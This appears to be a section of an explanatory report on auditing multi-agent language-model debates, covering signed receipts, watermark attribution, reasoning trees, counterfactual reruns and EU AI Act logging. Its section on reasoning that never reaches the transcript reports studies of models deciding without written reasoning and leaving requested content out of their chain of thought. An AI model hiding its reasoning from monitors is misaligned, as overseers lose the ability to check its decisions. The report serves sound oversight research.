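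Researchers tested the receipts by swapping claims, sources and logs between runs 1,280 times, and the software caught 1,275 of the swaps. Checking an ordinary citation stored next to a separate log caught only 18.0% of attempts to move a claim, because each part still looked valid by itself.

The method assumes that the recorder was honest and accurate during the run, and it checks only that the record is intact. The developers' simplest test counts a claim as supported if at least half of its words appear in the passage. If the source reads "the contract renews in March" and the claim is "the contract ends in March", four of the claim's five words match, so the critic's misreading would pass. The test accepted all 16 claims written to exploit this rule. A stricter rule wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims on a separate set of 384 pairs.

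Sometimes the log is unavailable, for example because someone pasted the agents' text into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes hiding a signature in the agents' wording. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of its next tokens. The change is too small to notice in a sentence, but over a longer passage an auditor who holds the keys can work out which agent's pattern fits best.

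With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5 mini, using the text without any signature, assigned 19% to 32% correctly. The signatures had no significant effect on accuracy in a three-agent debate on arithmetic and GSM8K.

Nian, Cao and colleagues also removed the agents' names from the 2025 failure logs. Accuracy at naming the responsible agent, using one reading of the log, fell from 54.3% to 4.2%, and recovering the names from signatures raised it to 24.5%. The method requires all the agents to cooperate, and heavy rewriting erodes the signatures. This seriously limits its use in debate, where a judge or summariser often writes the final text. The signature would then identify the agent that worded the report, even if every idea in it came from others.

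### Comparing arguments where they part

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that looks for the point where the agents began to disagree. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree in which agents that reason alike share a branch. At each fork, a model reads the shared steps and the next few on every branch, then chooses the branch with the best support.

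Replacing the majority vote at the end of four multi-agent systems with the tree method raised accuracy by about 3.2 points on average. For ordinary debate, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 56.3% to 59.9%, while a model that judged the complete answers scored 55.9%. The tree method also used 45% fewer tokens than that judge because it processes only the passages around each fork.

On GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong but a minority had the right answer, AgentAuditor chose the right answer 65.4% of the time. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the right answer 97.3% of the time. At those rates, it is more accurate than a majority vote if there is at least one question of the first kind for every 24 of the second.

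The agents ran on small, older models, and the tasks had short answers. The tree is still useful to an auditor, because it reduces several long arguments to a few places worth checking. But it doesn't reveal a mistake that all the agents make, because their reasoning doesn't fork there. For example, if both critics and the analyst wrongly believe that the supplier's contract ends in March, the tree has only one branch at that point.

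### Removing one message

An auditor can test a suspected cause by changing it. The software restores the debate to the moment before a message, runs it forward many times with the message in place, and then many times with the message removed or replaced. If the same outcome occurs in a share $p_1$ of runs with the message and $p_0$ without it, the message's average effect is

$$p_1-p_0$$

Suppose only one critic objected to the supplier's loan, and the bank reruns the debate from that point 100 times under each of three conditions. The numbers here are invented.

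| What the analyst reads | Runs that end in a high-risk rating |
|---|---|
| The original objection about the contract | 80 of 100 |
| No objection | 35 of 100 |
| An objection that the rating is complacent, with no facts | 70 of 100 |

The original objection raises the share of high-risk ratings by 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12. An objection with no facts raises it by 35 points, so most of the measured effect comes from being challenged, even though the analyst's message cites the contract. The remaining ten-point difference also has a margin of error of about 12, so the contract may have added nothing. The bank would need roughly 290 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

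Replacing a message is often more informative than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the prompt and removes a speaker. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages in whole debates with placebo messages taken from unrelated problems.

Removing messages one at a time can miss a cause. If two critics had misread the contract, deleting either objection might leave the rating almost unchanged, which would suggest that neither mattered. The auditor would have to remove both to see their effect. A debate with nine messages has 36 pairs, so testing each pair 100 times takes 3,600 reruns.

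These tests measure a tendency, but the bank may want to know whether the objection was necessary for one particular refusal. The invented numbers give only a range for how likely that is. Of 100 debates with the objection, 80 end in a high-risk rating, and 35 of the 100 would do so without it. If those 35 are all among the 80, the objection was necessary in 45 of the 80, or 56%. If the overlap is as small as possible, it was necessary in 65 of the 80, or 81%. More runs would make the two percentages more precise but would not close the gap between them.

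The same uncertainty affects the labels in the attribution experiments. Zhang, Yin and colleagues define a decisive error by assuming that the later steps go right once the error is corrected. Real agents might succeed in only 60% of reruns after the correction, so errors can be more or less decisive. Some researchers have begun to use reruns for attribution. According to Guo and colleagues, AgenTracer trains a model on the results of counterfactual replay, and FAMAS compares many executions of the same task.

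### Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

Many current models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Debate software normally passes only the answer to the other agents, and the developer may not receive the chain of thought either. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares providers' documentation from May 2026, OpenAI returned summaries of its models' reasoning, and several Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A trace can therefore store everything the developer received and still lack the text in which a critic reached its verdict.

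OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning, when it is available, can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only its actions and outputs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in December 2026 that this advantage is at risk. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

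*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models that AISI tested solved problems that would take about six minutes. Deciding whether a contract makes a borrower riskier, or whether a line of code contains a bug, may well take a person less than 40 minutes. An agent could settle such a question before it writes anything, and the reasons in its message might then play no part in the decision.

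AISI also explicitly told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not test debates, and it gave no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, finds that models that predict text better after their initial training, before any later tuning, also solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at controlling what it writes, as can training on text from other models. The researchers call these two abilities, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what is written, imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they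 expect written reasoning to become less revealing as models improve.

An agent's stated reasons may still be true, and an auditor can check them against the file. But they are weak evidence of what influenced the agent, even when the transcript contains many of them. The counterfactual test avoids this problem because it compares outcomes instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

### What the law requires

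Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot situations where the system may pose a risk, notice substantial changes to it and monitor how it operates. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

For the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, the Digital Omnibus amendments moved the duty's start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, they moved it from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

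Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and systems that prioritise patients in emergency care. A debate about a person's loan or the urgency of a child's hospital visit could therefore fall under Article 12. The credit category would not cover the supplier's loan, because the borrower is a company. Annex III does not list ordinary code review either.

Article 12 does not mention debates or require a log to contain every message between agents. Its only detailed list of required entries concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A log with the time, the input, the model version and the final rating might satisfy the article in some cases, even if it left out the whole discussion.

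Article 86 separately covers explanation. For most Annex III systems, a person significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank could keep a perfect log and still be unable to answer that request well. It could also take a clear answer from its agents' closing messages and name a contract that had little to do with the rating.

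### When debate makes an audit easier

There is a good case that debate still helps an auditor. A single agent may justify its rating without mentioning the doubts it considered. A critic has to state its objections, so someone can check them. If an agent misreads a file and writes that the supplier's contract ends in March, a loan officer can open the file and find the mistake in a minute. If a single agent had made the same mistake without stating it, the officer would have seen only a 20% estimate.

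In one of Qiu and Gill's code review experiments, the final review omitted a real bug. The written exchange showed that the critic had found the bug but then gave in to a reply that cited no code. If two reviewers had worked silently and returned only their verdicts, there would have been no record of how the bug was dropped.

Debate can also help people judge an answer they cannot easily check, as it did for the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment. However, those judges were deciding which answer was right, not tracing how a system had reached an answer.

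The benefit depends on how the system runs and stores the debate. Objections have to point to something outside the conversation, such as a line of code, a test result or a page in a file. The record has to keep each agent's first answer, written before it read the others, and show how each objection ended. Otherwise a critic that was right but gave in looks the same as one that was wrong. If the auditor sees only the closing statements, debate can make a conclusion harder to trace. Wan and colleagues found that many critical facts had disappeared from those statements by the third round.

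The length of a debate also makes it harder to audit. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine messages, and most of the text after the first exchange may be repetition. A single agent told to list its evidence, the strongest objection and its reply would produce one page to check, but it might omit an objection that a separate critic would have raised. Researchers could compare how hard the two kinds of record are to audit by planting the same errors in both and timing how long reviewers take to find them.
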